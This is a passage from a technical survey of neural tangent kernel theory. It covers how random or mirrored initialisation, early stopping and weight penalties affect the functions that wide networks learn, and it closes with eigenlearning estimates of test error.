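This distribution resembles a Bayesian posterior, but in general it cannot be obtained by conditioning any prior over functions on the data. With no training examples, the trained networks are the initial ones, so the prior would have to be the Gaussian process with covariance C. Conditioning this prior on exact labels gives the labels weights C(X, X)⁻¹C(X, x), whereas gradient descent on all the layers gives them weights K⁻¹k(X, x). For a single training input x₁, these weights are C(x, x₁)/C(x₁, x₁) and k(x, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁). They agree for all pairs of inputs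 only if k is a constant multiple of C.

Lee and colleagues give two cases in which the kernels do match. If gradient descent trains only the last layer, the tangent kernel is C itself, and each trained network is an exact draw from the posterior. If the network has no biases and its activation is the identity, the tangent kernel is a multiple of C.

The trained networks' mean prediction equals the posterior mean for a Gaussian prior with covariance k, but that posterior has a much larger spread than the networks' predictions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the prediction in the circle example.

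| | At 30° | At 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Wide networks with all layers trained | 0.545 ± 0.189 | −0.281 ± 0.406 |
| Posterior for the prior covariance C | 0.547 ± 0.189 | −0.347 ± 0.385 |
| Posterior for the prior covariance k | 0.545 ± 0.504 | −0.281 ± 0.770 |

The trained networks vary at least as much as the posterior for C. The posterior's weights give the best linear prediction of f₀(x) from f₀(X), so any other weights leave at least as much of the variance of f₀(x) unexplained.

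Lee and colleagues tested the formulas on an ensemble of 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8,192 and tanh activations. They trained every network by full-batch gradient descent on the same 128 examples and recorded the outputs at inputs on the line between two training inputs from different classes. The mean and variance across the ensemble followed the predicted curves closely throughout training. The posterior for C was similar to the final distribution but noticeably different. A sample of 100 networks determines a standard deviation only to within about 7%, so the test could not have revealed small errors in the variance.

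Jacot and colleagues ran a smaller test with much narrower networks, of widths 50 and 1,000. They trained ten randomly initialised networks of each width for 1,000 steps on four points of the unit circle. At both widths, the mean and variance of the final functions appeared close to those of the predicted Gaussian distribution.

### Ways to start from zero

The random remainder increases the test error on average. Zhang, Xu and colleagues proved that, when f₀ averages to zero, the expected squared error is the error from a zero start plus the expected square of the remainder. The cross term drops out because the remainder also averages to zero. In an individual network, the remainder can still reduce the error if it happens to move a prediction towards the truth.

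Setting all the weights to zero would make the output zero, but the gradient would also be zero, so the network could not learn. Setting only the output weights to zero avoids this problem but removes the hidden weights' contribution to the kernel. A wide ReLU network would then learn the same function as if only its output weights were trained.

Arora and colleagues multiply the network's output by a small number κ, as their equivalence theorem requires. The kernel becomes κ²k, but the factor κ² cancels in k(x, X)K⁻¹, so the ridgeless part of the limit stays the same and the remainder is multiplied by κ. They used κ = 0.05 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. In the circle example, this value would reduce the standard deviation at 30 degrees from 0.189 to about 0.009. It would also make the kernel 400 times smaller, so training at the same learning rate would take 400 times as long.

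Mirrored initialisation makes the output exactly zero. Take two copies of a network g with the same initial weights θ₀ but separate parameters θ′ and θ″, and train

f(x) = (g(x; θ′) − g(x; θ″))/√2.

The copies cancel before training. The gradient of f at the start consists of ∇g(x)/√2 for the weights of one copy and −∇g(x)/√2 for those of the other, so its inner product at two inputs is

½⟨∇g(x), ∇g(x′)⟩ + ½⟨∇g(x), ∇g(x′)⟩ = ⟨∇g(x), ∇g(x′)⟩.

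The minus signs cancel, so the tangent kernel is the same as that of g. Without the factor 1/√2, the kernel would be twice as large, which would double the speed of training but leave the endpoint unchanged. Training moves the two copies apart because their gradients have opposite signs.

Lazy training that comes from multiplying the network's output by a large factor also requires the initial output to be near zero, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach note in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed the mirrored construction for general networks and called it antisymmetrical initialisation. They reported that it sped up training and improved generalisation in experiments, including some with networks outside the kernel regime.

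If the network has one hidden layer, the mirror image can be built unit by unit. In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) draw random weights for half of the units, then copy each of these units and reverse the sign of the copy's output weight. A network of m units contains only m/2 independent ones, so its initial kernel fluctuates as much as that of a standard network half as wide.

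Two other methods leave the architecture alone. The first is to store the initial weights and use fₜ(x) − f₀(x) as the prediction, both during and after training. Because f₀ does not depend on the weights being trained, subtracting it does not change the gradient or the kernel. This amounts to mirroring with one copy frozen, and it requires evaluating two networks for each prediction.

Averaging N independently trained networks divides the standard deviation of the remainder by √N, so matching κ = 0.05 would take 400 networks. Unlike the other methods, averaging does not change how each network is trained.

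### A random start and the rate of learning

Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, asked how fast the extra error shrinks as the number of examples grows. They first proved that a wide ReLU network with a standard random start follows the kernel equation started from a Gaussian function f₀. If the network is wide enough, the gap between its output and the kernel solution is small at all times and at all inputs in a bounded region simultaneously, whereas the theorem of Lee and colleagues covers one input at a time.

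They then moved f₀ from the start of training into the target. Let f° be the true function. The difference fₜ − f₀ follows the zero-start equation with the labels y − f₀(X), and

fₜ − f° = (fₜ − f₀) − (f° − f₀).

At every time t, a network that starts at f₀ and learns f° has the same error as one that starts at zero and learns f° − f₀. The explicit solution in their paper has the wrong sign in front of the kernel term and omits t, but the equivalence is correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for the end of training.

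The difficulty of learning f° − f₀ depends on how smooth f₀ is. Chen and colleagues measure smoothness relative to the kernel. They expand a function as f = Σⱼ cⱼψⱼ, where ψⱼ is the kernel's eigenfunction with eigenvalue μⱼ, and say that f has smoothness s if Σⱼ cⱼ²/μⱼˢ is finite. At s = 1 this sum is the squared kernel norm.

On a d-dimensional sphere, k and C have the same eigenfunctions. The eigenvalues of k fall like j^(−(d+1)/d) and those of C like j^(−(d+3)/d). The eigenvalues of C are the variances of the coefficients of f₀, so the expected value of the sum for f₀ behaves like

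Σⱼ j^(−(d+3)/d + s(d+1)/d),

which is finite exactly when s < 3/(d + 1). Chen and colleagues proved that, with probability one, f₀ has every smoothness below this threshold and none at or above it. They extended the result from spheres to bounded regions with smooth boundaries.

In every dimension d, f₀ has just under one and a half derivatives in the Sobolev sense, but a finite kernel norm requires (d + 1)/2. In the infinite-width limit, f₀ therefore has infinite kernel norm when d ≥ 2. Subtracting f₀ from a very smooth target leaves a target as rough as f₀. If f° has a finite norm, the trained function still has an infinite one, although its distance from f₀ is finite.

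The resulting rate comes from balancing two errors. Suppose training has fitted about J leading modes. The part of f₀ in the remaining modes contributes a squared error of about Σⱼ₍ⱼ>J₎ j^(−(d+3)/d) ≈ J^(−3/d), and noise in the labels contributes about J/n. The sum is smallest when J is about n^(d/(d+3)), and its value is then of order

n^(−3/(d+3)).

Chen and colleagues proved that, with a suitable stopping time, the error's rate of decay comes arbitrarily close to this exponent whenever the target's smoothness is at least 3/(d + 1). They also proved a matching lower bound for noisy labels and inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The bound holds for every stopping time that grows with n, so the error cannot fall faster than this, however smooth the target is.

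Noise is only part of the cause. Even with exact labels, the remainder is f₀ minus a reconstruction of f₀ from n of its values. The average squared error of any such reconstruction is at least the total variance in the modes after the first n, which is of order n^(−3/d).

Networks whose output starts at zero do much better on smooth targets. In a study of problems in which one learning task contains another, El Khoury and colleagues bound the error of ordinary regression with mirrored networks and early stopping. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error falls like n^(−s(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)) for a target of smoothness s, up to s = 2. The following table compares the exponents for ten input dimensions.

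| Start and target, d = 10 | Error falls like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero start, s = 2 | n^(−0.69) | 2.7 times as much |
| Zero start, s = 1 | n^(−0.52) | 3.8 times as much |
| Random start, any smooth target | n^(−0.23) | 20 times as much |

For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the exponent for a random start is 3/787, so halving the error would take about 2²⁶² times as many examples. For a zero start and a target with s = 1, it would still take about 4 times as many.

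Chen and colleagues compared the standard and mirrored starts on artificial data with d = 5 and d = 10. The inputs were random points on a sphere, and the labels were (Σⱼ xⱼ)² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. This target is very smooth because it contains only the first few eigenfunctions. For each sample size n, they trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 20n units for 10n epochs and recorded the lowest test error during training, averaged over 20 trials. In both dimensions, the error fell faster with n from the mirrored start, as the theory predicts. Because the width had to grow with n, the experiments cover only a narrow range of sample sizes and are weak evidence for the exact exponents.

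Chen and colleagues also estimated the smoothness of the labels in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using 3,000 images from each. They decomposed the labels into eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and measured how quickly the components decayed. The estimates were far above 3/(d + 1), which is about 0.004 for 784 pixels and 0.001 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. In the kernel limit, a standard random start should therefore interfere with learning these labels. Real networks start this way and perform well on high-dimensional data, so Chen and colleagues infer that the theory may not fully explain the networks' performance. They also recommend mirrored initialisation in practice.

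The conflict with practice is less certain than the theorems. The upper bound assumes that the input density is bounded above and below by positive constants throughout a d-dimensional region, and the lower bound assumes a uniform distribution on a sphere. Natural images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, so the dimension that matters for the rate may be much smaller than the number of pixels.

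The exponent also does not determine how large the extra error is at a given sample size. Multiplying the output by κ leaves the exponent unchanged but multiplies the extra squared error at the end of training by κ², or 1/400 for κ = 0.05. Classification accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so a remainder that counts fully towards squared error can leave accuracy unchanged. The argument is strongest for regression when the initial output is as large as the labels and the inputs really vary in many directions.

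## Early stopping and weight penalties as non-zero regularisation

A wide network with zero initial output reaches the ridgeless estimator only if training runs to convergence and the objective has no penalty. Practitioners often stop earlier or penalise the weights. In the kernel regime, either measure can leave part of the labels unfitted, and the unfitted fraction along each eigenvector of K depends only on its eigenvalue.

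### Two filters on the eigenvalues

Gradient flow shrinks the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s to e^(−st) of its initial size, so stopping at time t keeps the fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the labels' component in that direction. Ridge regression keeps the fraction s/(s + λ), because its predictions on the training inputs are K(K + λI)⁻¹y. At any input, both estimators have the form

f(x) = Σᵢ g(sᵢ)(uᵢᵀy)φᵢ(x),

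where φᵢ again extends the eigenvector uᵢ to all inputs. The function g is called a spectral filter. The ridgeless estimator has g = 1.

Setting λ = 1/t makes the two filters similar. The ridge filter becomes st/(1 + st), and both filters are close to st when st is small. They differ more on the modes that training fits quickly. At st = 10, early stopping leaves about 0.005% of the component unfitted, while ridge leaves 9%. For the two training points on the circle, the estimators compare as follows.

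| | Early stopping, t = 1 | Ridge, λ = 1 | Ridgeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction kept along (1, 1), s = 2.942 | 0.947 | 0.746 | 1 |
| Fraction kept along (1, −1), s = 1.058 | 0.653 | 0.514 | 1 |
| Output at 0° (label 1) | 0.800 | 0.630 | 1 |
| Output at 60° (label 0) | 0.147 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Prediction at 30° | 0.516 | 0.407 | 0.545 |

The filters agree at an eigenvalue s only when λ = s/(e^(st) − 1), so no single λ makes them agree at every eigenvalue. But *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proved that early stopping exactly solves a penalised problem in which each eigenvector has its own penalty strength. In the example, the strengths at t = 1 are 0.164 along (1, 1) and 0.563 along (1, −1). The strength approaches 1/t as the eigenvalue approaches zero, which is why λ = 1/t is the natural match.

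### How far apart the errors can be

Suppose the labels are true values plus noise that has mean zero and variance σ² and is uncorrelated between examples. If the true values have the component c along an eigenvector, the expected squared error in that direction is

e^(−2st)c² + (1 − e^(−st))²σ² for early stopping, and

c²/(1 + st)² + (st/(1 + st))²σ² for ridge with λ = 1/t.

The first term in each line is the signal the estimator misses, and the second is the noise it fits. Early stopping never misses more signal than ridge, because e^(st) is at least 1 + st. It fits more noise, but its filter is at most 1.2985 times the ridge filter, with the maximum near st = 1.79. Squaring this maximum ratio gives the bound of Ali and colleagues that, at λ = 1/t, the risk (expected squared error) of early stopping is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge.

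This bound holds for every t, every set of features and every true weight vector if risk means the error in the weights or in the predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over true weight vectors with uncorrelated entries of mean zero and equal variance. They do not know whether it holds for each fixed vector.

The risk of ridge has no similar bound relative to that of early stopping. With noiseless labels, the squared error of ridge along an eigenvector with st = 10 is about four million times that of early stopping. In the circle example, with true values 1 and 0, early stopping at t = 1 has a smaller risk at the training inputs than ridge with λ = 1 if the standard deviation of the noise is below 0.42, and a larger risk if it is above.

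When early stopping and ridge regression are each tuned to minimise risk averaged over the true weight vectors, their risks are closer. The best λ is the noise variance divided by the variance of each true weight. No stopping time has a lower average risk than ridge regression with this λ, but the best stopping time has at most 1.2147 times that risk. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 Gaussian features, the ratio at the two optima was 1.0036. Over the whole path, the ratio was at most 1.2164 when the estimators were matched by λ = 1/t, and at most 1.0050 when they were matched by norm. Ali and colleagues have no theory for why matching by norm works so much better.

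### Optimal rates for networks stopped early

A bound relative to ridge does not determine how fast the error falls as n grows. Lai and colleagues answered this in 2023 for one input dimension and one hidden layer: with early stopping, a wide ReLU network reaches a squared error of order n^(−2/3), the best possible rate for target functions of finite kernel norm. Li and colleagues extended the result to d dimensions and deeper networks. For a bounded target of smoothness β (the scale on which β = 1 means a finite kernel norm), the squared error is of order

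n^(−β(d+1)/(β(d+1)+d))

whenever β > 1/(d + 1). No estimator has a faster rate over all targets of that smoothness.

The stopping time again balances missed signal against fitted noise. By time t, training has fitted the modes whose eigenvalues exceed about 1/t. The eigenvalues of K are roughly n times those of the kernel, which fall like j^(−(d+1)/d), so the number of fitted modes J is about (nt)^(d/(d+1)). The unfitted modes add about J^(−β(d+1)/d) to the squared error, and the noise adds about J/n. For β = 1, these two terms balance when t is of order n^(−d/(2d+1)). The best t shrinks as n grows because the loss is a sum over examples, so more examples make training faster. The matching ridge strength, 1/t, grows almost as fast as √n when d is large.

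For very smooth targets, error falls faster with sample size n under early stopping than under ridge. Ridge leaves a fraction of about λ/s of each leading component unfitted, however smooth the target is, so its rate stops improving at β = 2. With one input dimension, ridge's best rate is n^(−4/5), while early stopping reaches n^(−8/9) at β = 4.

The optimal stopping time depends on β, which is unknown in practice. Li and colleagues proved that choosing the time by cross-validation still gives the optimal rate if the number of held-out examples is at least a fixed fraction of n. They try a geometric sequence of stopping times, clip the predictions to the range of the labels and keep the time with the smallest error on the held-out examples.

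These results require light-tailed noise and a width polynomial in n and 1/λₘᵢₙ. They also require the network to match the kernel at all inputs at once, because the error is an average over inputs. For deep networks, the bound on the mismatch shrinks only like m^(−1/12), up to a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about 4,000 times the width. Both papers use mirrored initialisation to make the network's initial output zero. With standard random initialisation, the slower rate of Chen and colleagues applies to smooth targets.

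### A penalty anchored at the initial weights

A ridge term can also enter through the objective. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, add a penalty on the distance from the initial weights:

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + ½ λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

In the linearised network with zero initial output, this is exactly the kernel ridge objective. The gradient of the penalty is λ(θ − θ₀), which is a combination of training gradients whenever θ − θ₀ is one, so training still moves only in the span of those gradients. Within that span, ‖θ − θ₀‖ equals the kernel norm of the function. Gradient flow therefore gives

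fₜ(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹(I − e^(−(K+λI)t))y,

which tends to the ridge estimator. Every component now settles at a rate of at least λ, so training ends in reasonable time even if K has tiny eigenvalues.

Hu and colleagues proposed a second method that gives the same estimator without an explicit penalty. They give each training example its own trainable number bᵢ, starting at zero, fit the labels with f(xᵢ; θ) + √λ bᵢ, and discard the bᵢ after training. Each bᵢ adds a feature that only its own example has and that can fit part of that example's label. These features change the kernel matrix from K to K + λI, so ridge regression is ridgeless regression with an enlarged kernel. In the linearised network, the weights θ are the same under both methods at every step of gradient descent.

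Ordinary weight decay penalises ½λ‖θ‖² instead, which pulls the weights towards zero. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, point out that this biases the solution even in the kernel regime, however small λ is. For the linearised network with zero initial output, the minimiser predicts

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹(y + g(X)) − g(x), with g(x) = ⟨∇f₀(x), θ₀⟩.

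As λ goes to zero, the terms in g generally do not cancel at new inputs. Mirrored initialisation makes g zero, but the real network still leaves the kernel regime because its kernel depends on the random weights that the penalty removes.

The toy network f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼwⱼx makes this visible. With weight decay, its kernel at the single training input follows

ds/dt = −(4/m)f(f − y) − 2λs.

Only the first term vanishes at large width. For λ = 0.1, the kernel of a very wide network halves every 3.5 units of time. If the label is 3, training ends at the output 3 − λ√m, or at 0 if that is negative. With m = 100 units the final output is 2, and with m = 10,000 it is 0, so the network loses everything it had learned. Under the anchored penalty with an initial kernel value of 2, a wide network ends near 2 × 3/2.1 ≈ 2.86, as ridge regression does.

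Hu and colleagues assumed that the real network stays close to its linearisation under the anchored penalty. This needed a new proof, because the earlier ones rely on the training error decaying to zero, and the penalty prevents that. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks*, supplied it by following the gradient of the penalised loss instead. The Hessian of this loss is

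JᵀJ + λI + Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f(xᵢ).

The first term is never negative and the last is of order 1/√m, so in a wide network every eigenvalue is close to λ or above it. The gradient therefore decays exponentially, the weights stay within a fixed distance of θ₀, and the network remains within order 1/√m of its linearisation at all times. Unlike the proofs without a penalty, this proof does not require λₘᵢₙ > 0.

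### The penalty strength as a noise variance

The ridge estimator is also the posterior mean under a Gaussian process prior with covariance k when the labels contain independent Gaussian noise of variance λ. Training without a penalty corresponds to assuming noiseless labels. With the anchored penalty, the user chooses the noise variance, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues emphasise. In the circle example, λ = 1 means assuming noise with a standard deviation of 1, which explains why the prediction at 30 degrees falls from 0.545 to 0.407. If the prior covariance is a multiple ck of the kernel, a noise variance σ² corresponds to λ = σ²/c.

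The correspondence extends to other prior means. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues train the shifted network f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀) + μ(x), where μ is any fixed function. In the infinite-width limit, it ends at

μ(x) + k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹(y − μ(X)).

This is the posterior mean for the prior mean μ, and it does not depend on the random start. A single network can therefore compute it without an ensemble or a matrix inversion. The network does not provide the posterior variance.

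Experiments tested the theory by training networks on a few hundred noisy values of sin x + cos 2x and comparing them with kernel ridge regression. For networks with one to three hidden layers, the differences in weights and predictions both shrank as width increased. These experiments check the approximation on an easy one-dimensional problem and do not show that the penalty improves predictions on real data.

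### Training on partly wrong labels

Hu and colleagues used the penalty to limit the damage from noisy labels. Let y now stand for the clean labels, which the learner does not see, and let σ measure the size of the added noise. For losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction does, they bound the expected loss on clean data by

½(√λ + C)√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + C′σ/√λ,

plus terms that vanish as n grows, where C and C′ are constants and yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of the clean labels' minimum-norm interpolant. A larger λ reduces the effect of the noise but raises the first term. If the clean labels come from a function of finite kernel norm, taking λ of order √n makes the bound fall like n^(−1/4). The optimal rate for early stopping on such targets, converted from squared error to error, is n^(−(d+1)/(4d+2)), which is only slightly faster in high dimensions.

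For two classes with labels flipped at rate p, the noise terms carry a factor of 1/(1 − 2p). The bound therefore becomes useless as p approaches one half, where the labels contain no information.

Hu and colleagues tested both methods on the digits 5 and 8 from MNIST, using a wide network with one hidden layer. The two methods had essentially the same test error, as the theory predicts. Their error was close to the error with early stopping and much lower than with gradient descent run to the end.

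They also trained ResNet-34, a standard deep image network, on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced by random wrong ones. The table gives test accuracy after training with squared error. Early stopping used the epoch with the best validation accuracy, while the method with one extra number per example ran to the last epoch.

| Wrong labels | Early stopping | Extra number per example |
|---|---|---|
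| 0% | 93.88% | 94.25% |
| 20% | 89.96% | 92.31% |
| 40% | 85.92% | 88.92% |
| 60% | 78.68% | 83.90% |

Hu and colleagues think that this network was probably outside the kernel regime, so their theory does not explain the improvement.

### What happens to the penalty once features change

Outside the kernel regime, the training gradients change direction as the weights move, so gradient flow follows a curved path and may not end at the weights closest to θ₀ that fit the data. The anchored penalty does select those weights as λ goes to zero. Whittle and colleagues proved that the two methods reach different weights in wide networks that learn features, under a condition that keeps the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel matrix away from zero and infinity.

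Their illustration is the model θ₁θ₂x with one example, where the weights differ but all weights that fit the example give the same function. In a slightly different model, the functions differ too. Take f(x) = ax₁ + (b² − 1)x₂, start at a = 0 and b = 1, and fit the label 1 at x = (1, 1). Gradient flow keeps b = e^(2a) and ends at about 0.153x₁ + 0.847x₂. The vanishing anchored penalty gives 0.134x₁ + 0.866x₂, and the minimum-norm interpolant of the initial kernel is 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂.

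With a small λ, this bias takes a long time to appear. Training first follows the unpenalised path almost to its end. The penalty then slowly moves the weights along directions that leave the training outputs unchanged but can alter predictions elsewhere. The method with one extra number per example avoids this drift because each update of θ remains a combination of the current training gradients. If the kernel's eigenvalues stay away from zero, this method's endpoint approaches that of unpenalised training as λ goes to zero. The two methods of Hu and colleagues are therefore equivalent only while the kernel is fixed.

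Whittle and colleagues propose geodesic ridge, a penalty that measures distance along the curved surface that training follows instead of in a straight line. It reduces to the anchored penalty in the kernel regime and leaves the endpoint of gradient flow unbiased, but it requires too much computation for large networks. Their practical substitute, arc ridge, penalises the squared length of the path travelled so far. Its gradient points along the path, so it acts much like early stopping.

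They compared the penalties on two tasks that start from pretrained networks: estimating age from photographs of faces and predicting review scores from text. At high strengths, ordinary weight decay and the anchored penalty sharply increased the test error, while arc ridge increased it only mildly. At low strengths and with early stopping, all three performed about equally well. The experiments show that arc ridge is safer when the penalty is too strong, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned anchored penalty.

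## Which functions the kernel limit learns from few examples

In the kernel limit, a fully trained network with zero initial output predicts k(x, X)K⁻¹y at a new input x, so its test error depends on the kernel, the true function and the number of examples. Researchers first bounded this error using the norm of the interpolant. Later they estimated its average over random training sets, and these estimates show which parts of a function the network can recover from a given number of examples.

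### A bound from the norm of the interpolant

In their study of networks with one hidden layer, Arora and colleagues proved that the expected loss on new data is at most

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n)

plus a term of order √(log(n/(λₘᵢₙδ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss can be any function with values between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does. Only the hidden ReLU weights train, the initial weights are very small, and the width must exceed a polynomial in n, 1/λₘᵢₙ and 1/δ. For inputs of length one with cosine u, the kernel is u(π − arccos u)/(2π), so k(x, x) = ½.

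The proof limits the set of functions that training could have reached. The final function has a kernel norm of about B = √(yᵀK⁻¹y), the distance that the weights travel. To measure how flexible the functions of norm at most B are, one asks how well they can match random signs εᵢ = ±1 at the training inputs. The reproducing identity and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢf(xᵢ) = (1/n)⟨f, Σᵢ εᵢk(·, xᵢ)⟩ ≤ (B/n)‖Σᵢ εᵢk(·, xᵢ)‖.

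The squared norm on the right averages Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) = n/2, because the cross terms cancel. The average best match, which statisticians call the Rademacher complexity of the set, is therefore at most B/√(2n). By a standard theorem, the expected loss of every function in the set exceeds its training loss by at most twice this complexity, plus a small term. The training loss here is zero, so the leading term of the bound is 2B/√(2n).

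For random labels of ±1, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of K. Since the eigenvalues average ½, this sum is at least 2n, and the expression under the root averages at least 4. The bound then usually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, which is correct because no method can predict random labels. If the labels are values of (β·x)ᵖ, where p is 1 or an even number, √(yᵀK⁻¹y) never exceeds 3p‖β‖ᵖ, however many examples there are. For a linear function with ‖β‖ = 1, 1,800 examples reduce the leading term to 0.1. Sums of such functions also have finite bounds. The result excludes odd powers from three upwards because a network without biases has no kernel eigenfunctions of those frequencies.

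Arora and colleagues computed the leading term for two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images from each dataset and replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. As that share grew, the term and the test error of networks with 10,000 hidden units rose almost together. Calculating the term requires only the training data, so it can be used to distinguish true labels from random ones before any network is trained.

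The bound is a crude forecast of test error. It covers the worst function of a given norm and reduces the labels to a single number, so it cannot be used to tell which components of the true function the network has recovered. The bound's leading term also falls no faster than 1/√n for a fixed true function, however smooth that function is.

### n units of learning from n examples

The average-case theory treats each component of the true function separately. The function is f° = Σⱼ vⱼψⱼ, where the ψⱼ are the kernel's orthogonal eigenfunctions, with mean square one and eigenvalues μⱼ. Then vⱼ² is the function's power in mode j, and the kernel is k(x, x′) = Σⱼ μⱼψⱼ(x)ψⱼ(x′).

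Suppose the labels come from ψⱼ alone. The ridgeless estimator then contains ψⱼ with the coefficient

Lⱼ = μⱼψⱼ(X)ᵀK⁻¹ψⱼ(X),

along with spurious contributions from other modes. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means full recovery. Because K = Σⱼ μⱼψⱼ(X)ψⱼ(X)ᵀ, adding up the coefficients gives

Σⱼ Lⱼ = trace(K⁻¹K) = n.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, call Lⱼ the learnability of mode j and this identity a conservation law. It holds exactly for every training set with an invertible K, and for any complete orthogonal set of functions, not only the eigenfunctions. Because the learnabilities sum to n, the number of examples, changing the kernel can raise some only by lowering others. Simon and colleagues ran a small test with ten points on a circle, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The learnabilities summed to n exactly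 for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks.

To find how the n units divide, take mode j out of K and call the remainder K₋ⱼ. The formula for the inverse of a matrix plus a rank-one term gives

Lⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + 1/qⱼ), with qⱼ = ψⱼ(X)ᵀK₋ⱼ⁻¹ψⱼ(X).

This is still exact. The approximation is to treat the values of ψⱼ at the training inputs as independent random numbers that have nothing to do with the other modes. Then qⱼ is close to the trace of K₋ⱼ⁻¹, which hardly depends on which single mode is missing. All the numbers 1/qⱼ are therefore close to one constant c, and the conservation law fixes its value:

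Lⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + c), where Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + c) = n.

The estimator recovers nearly all of a mode whose eigenvalue is far above c, half of a mode whose eigenvalue equals c, and almost nothing of a mode whose eigenvalue is far below c. More examples lower c, so the estimator can also recover modes with smaller eigenvalues.

### A ridge that nobody added

The constant c acts as a ridge term although λ is zero. If we could observe f° at every input and minimised the mean squared error plus c‖f‖², we would recover exactly the fraction μⱼ/(μⱼ + c) of each mode. The ridgeless estimator still matches every training label, but the shrinkage appears when we average its predictions over many random training sets.

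The implicit ridge comes from the weak modes. For a mode with μⱼ far below c, Lⱼ is about μⱼ/c. If T is the sum of all these small eigenvalues, the equation for c becomes

Σ Lⱼ + T/c = n,

where the sum now runs over the stronger modes only. An explicit ridge of strength λ adds a term λ/c in the same place. The weak modes together therefore have the effect of a ridge of strength T. In the kernel matrix, they add about T to each diagonal entry and little elsewhere, just as a ridge term would.

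The equation with an explicit ridge also suggests an explanation for the deep bootstrap, a pattern observed by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues. They found that a network's test error after a given number of training steps hardly depends on how many examples it has, until it has almost fitted them all. Early stopping resembles a ridge, and for a loss averaged over the examples, a fixed number of steps corresponds to a fixed λ/n. The constant c cannot fall below λ/n. With many examples, c is already close to this minimum, so extra examples change little. With few examples, the weak modes determine c, so extra training changes little. Simon and colleagues found both regimes in kernel ridge regression on MNIST, with curves much like those of a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10. The ResNet's curves may still have a different cause, since they trained it with a different loss and with data augmentation.

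### From recovered fractions to test error

On average the estimator misses the fraction 1 − Lⱼ of each mode, which contributes (1 − Lⱼ)²vⱼ² to the squared error. It also varies from one training set to another, because the part of the target that it cannot recover acts like noise on the training labels, and it fits that noise. Simon and colleagues find that the variance of its coefficient in mode j is RLⱼ²/n, where R is the test error itself. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², and R is measured against equally noisy test labels, then

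R = Σⱼ (1 − Lⱼ)²vⱼ² + σ² + (R/n) Σⱼ Lⱼ².

Solving for R gives the central formula of the theory:

R = n/(n − Σⱼ Lⱼ²) · [Σⱼ (1 − Lⱼ)²vⱼ² + σ²].

The prefactor is always above 1. It equals the test error after training on labels that are pure noise with variance 1, so how it changes as n grows determines how much label noise raises the test error.

Peter Sollich derived an equivalent estimate for Gaussian processes in 2001. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) applies the idea to tangent kernels. It treats n as continuous and derives how one more example changes the average estimator, replacing the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages. The paper also obtains the same result with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data. *Spectral Bias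 and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) uses the replica method to extend the result to noisy labels and functions that the kernel cannot express.

Of these derivations, only that of the conservation law is rigorous. The others assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and that independent Gaussian numbers can replace the values of the eigenfunctions. The second assumption is not literally true. On a circle, for example, the values of sin θ and cos θ at an input determine the values of all the higher-frequency waves at that input. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that the substitution is harmless in certain high-dimensional settings, but note that it is not quite accurate for some noisy low-dimensional problems.

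### An example with three groups of modes

Let the kernel have one mode with eigenvalue 1, ten with eigenvalue 0.1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001. Each group has a total eigenvalue of 1. With 20 examples, c must satisfy

1/(1 + c) + 1/(0.1 + c) + 1/(0.001 + c) = 20,

which gives c ≈ 0.074. The learnabilities are 0.931 for the top mode, 0.575 for each of the ten and 0.013 for each of the thousand. Although the estimator recovers hardly anything of any single weak mode, the thousand together take 13.3 of the 20 units. Replacing them by an explicit ridge of strength 1, their total eigenvalue, would give almost the same c, 0.075.

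The squared learnabilities add up to about 4.35, so the prefactor is 20/(20 − 4.35) ≈ 1.28. Label noise of variance 0.1 would contribute 0.128 to the test error. The table gives the test error without noise for a target with power 1 in a single mode. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

| Examples n | Implicit ridge c | Target: the top mode | Target: one of the ten | Target: one of the thousand |
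|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.420 | 0.106 | 0.790 | 1.205 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.231 | 1.244 |
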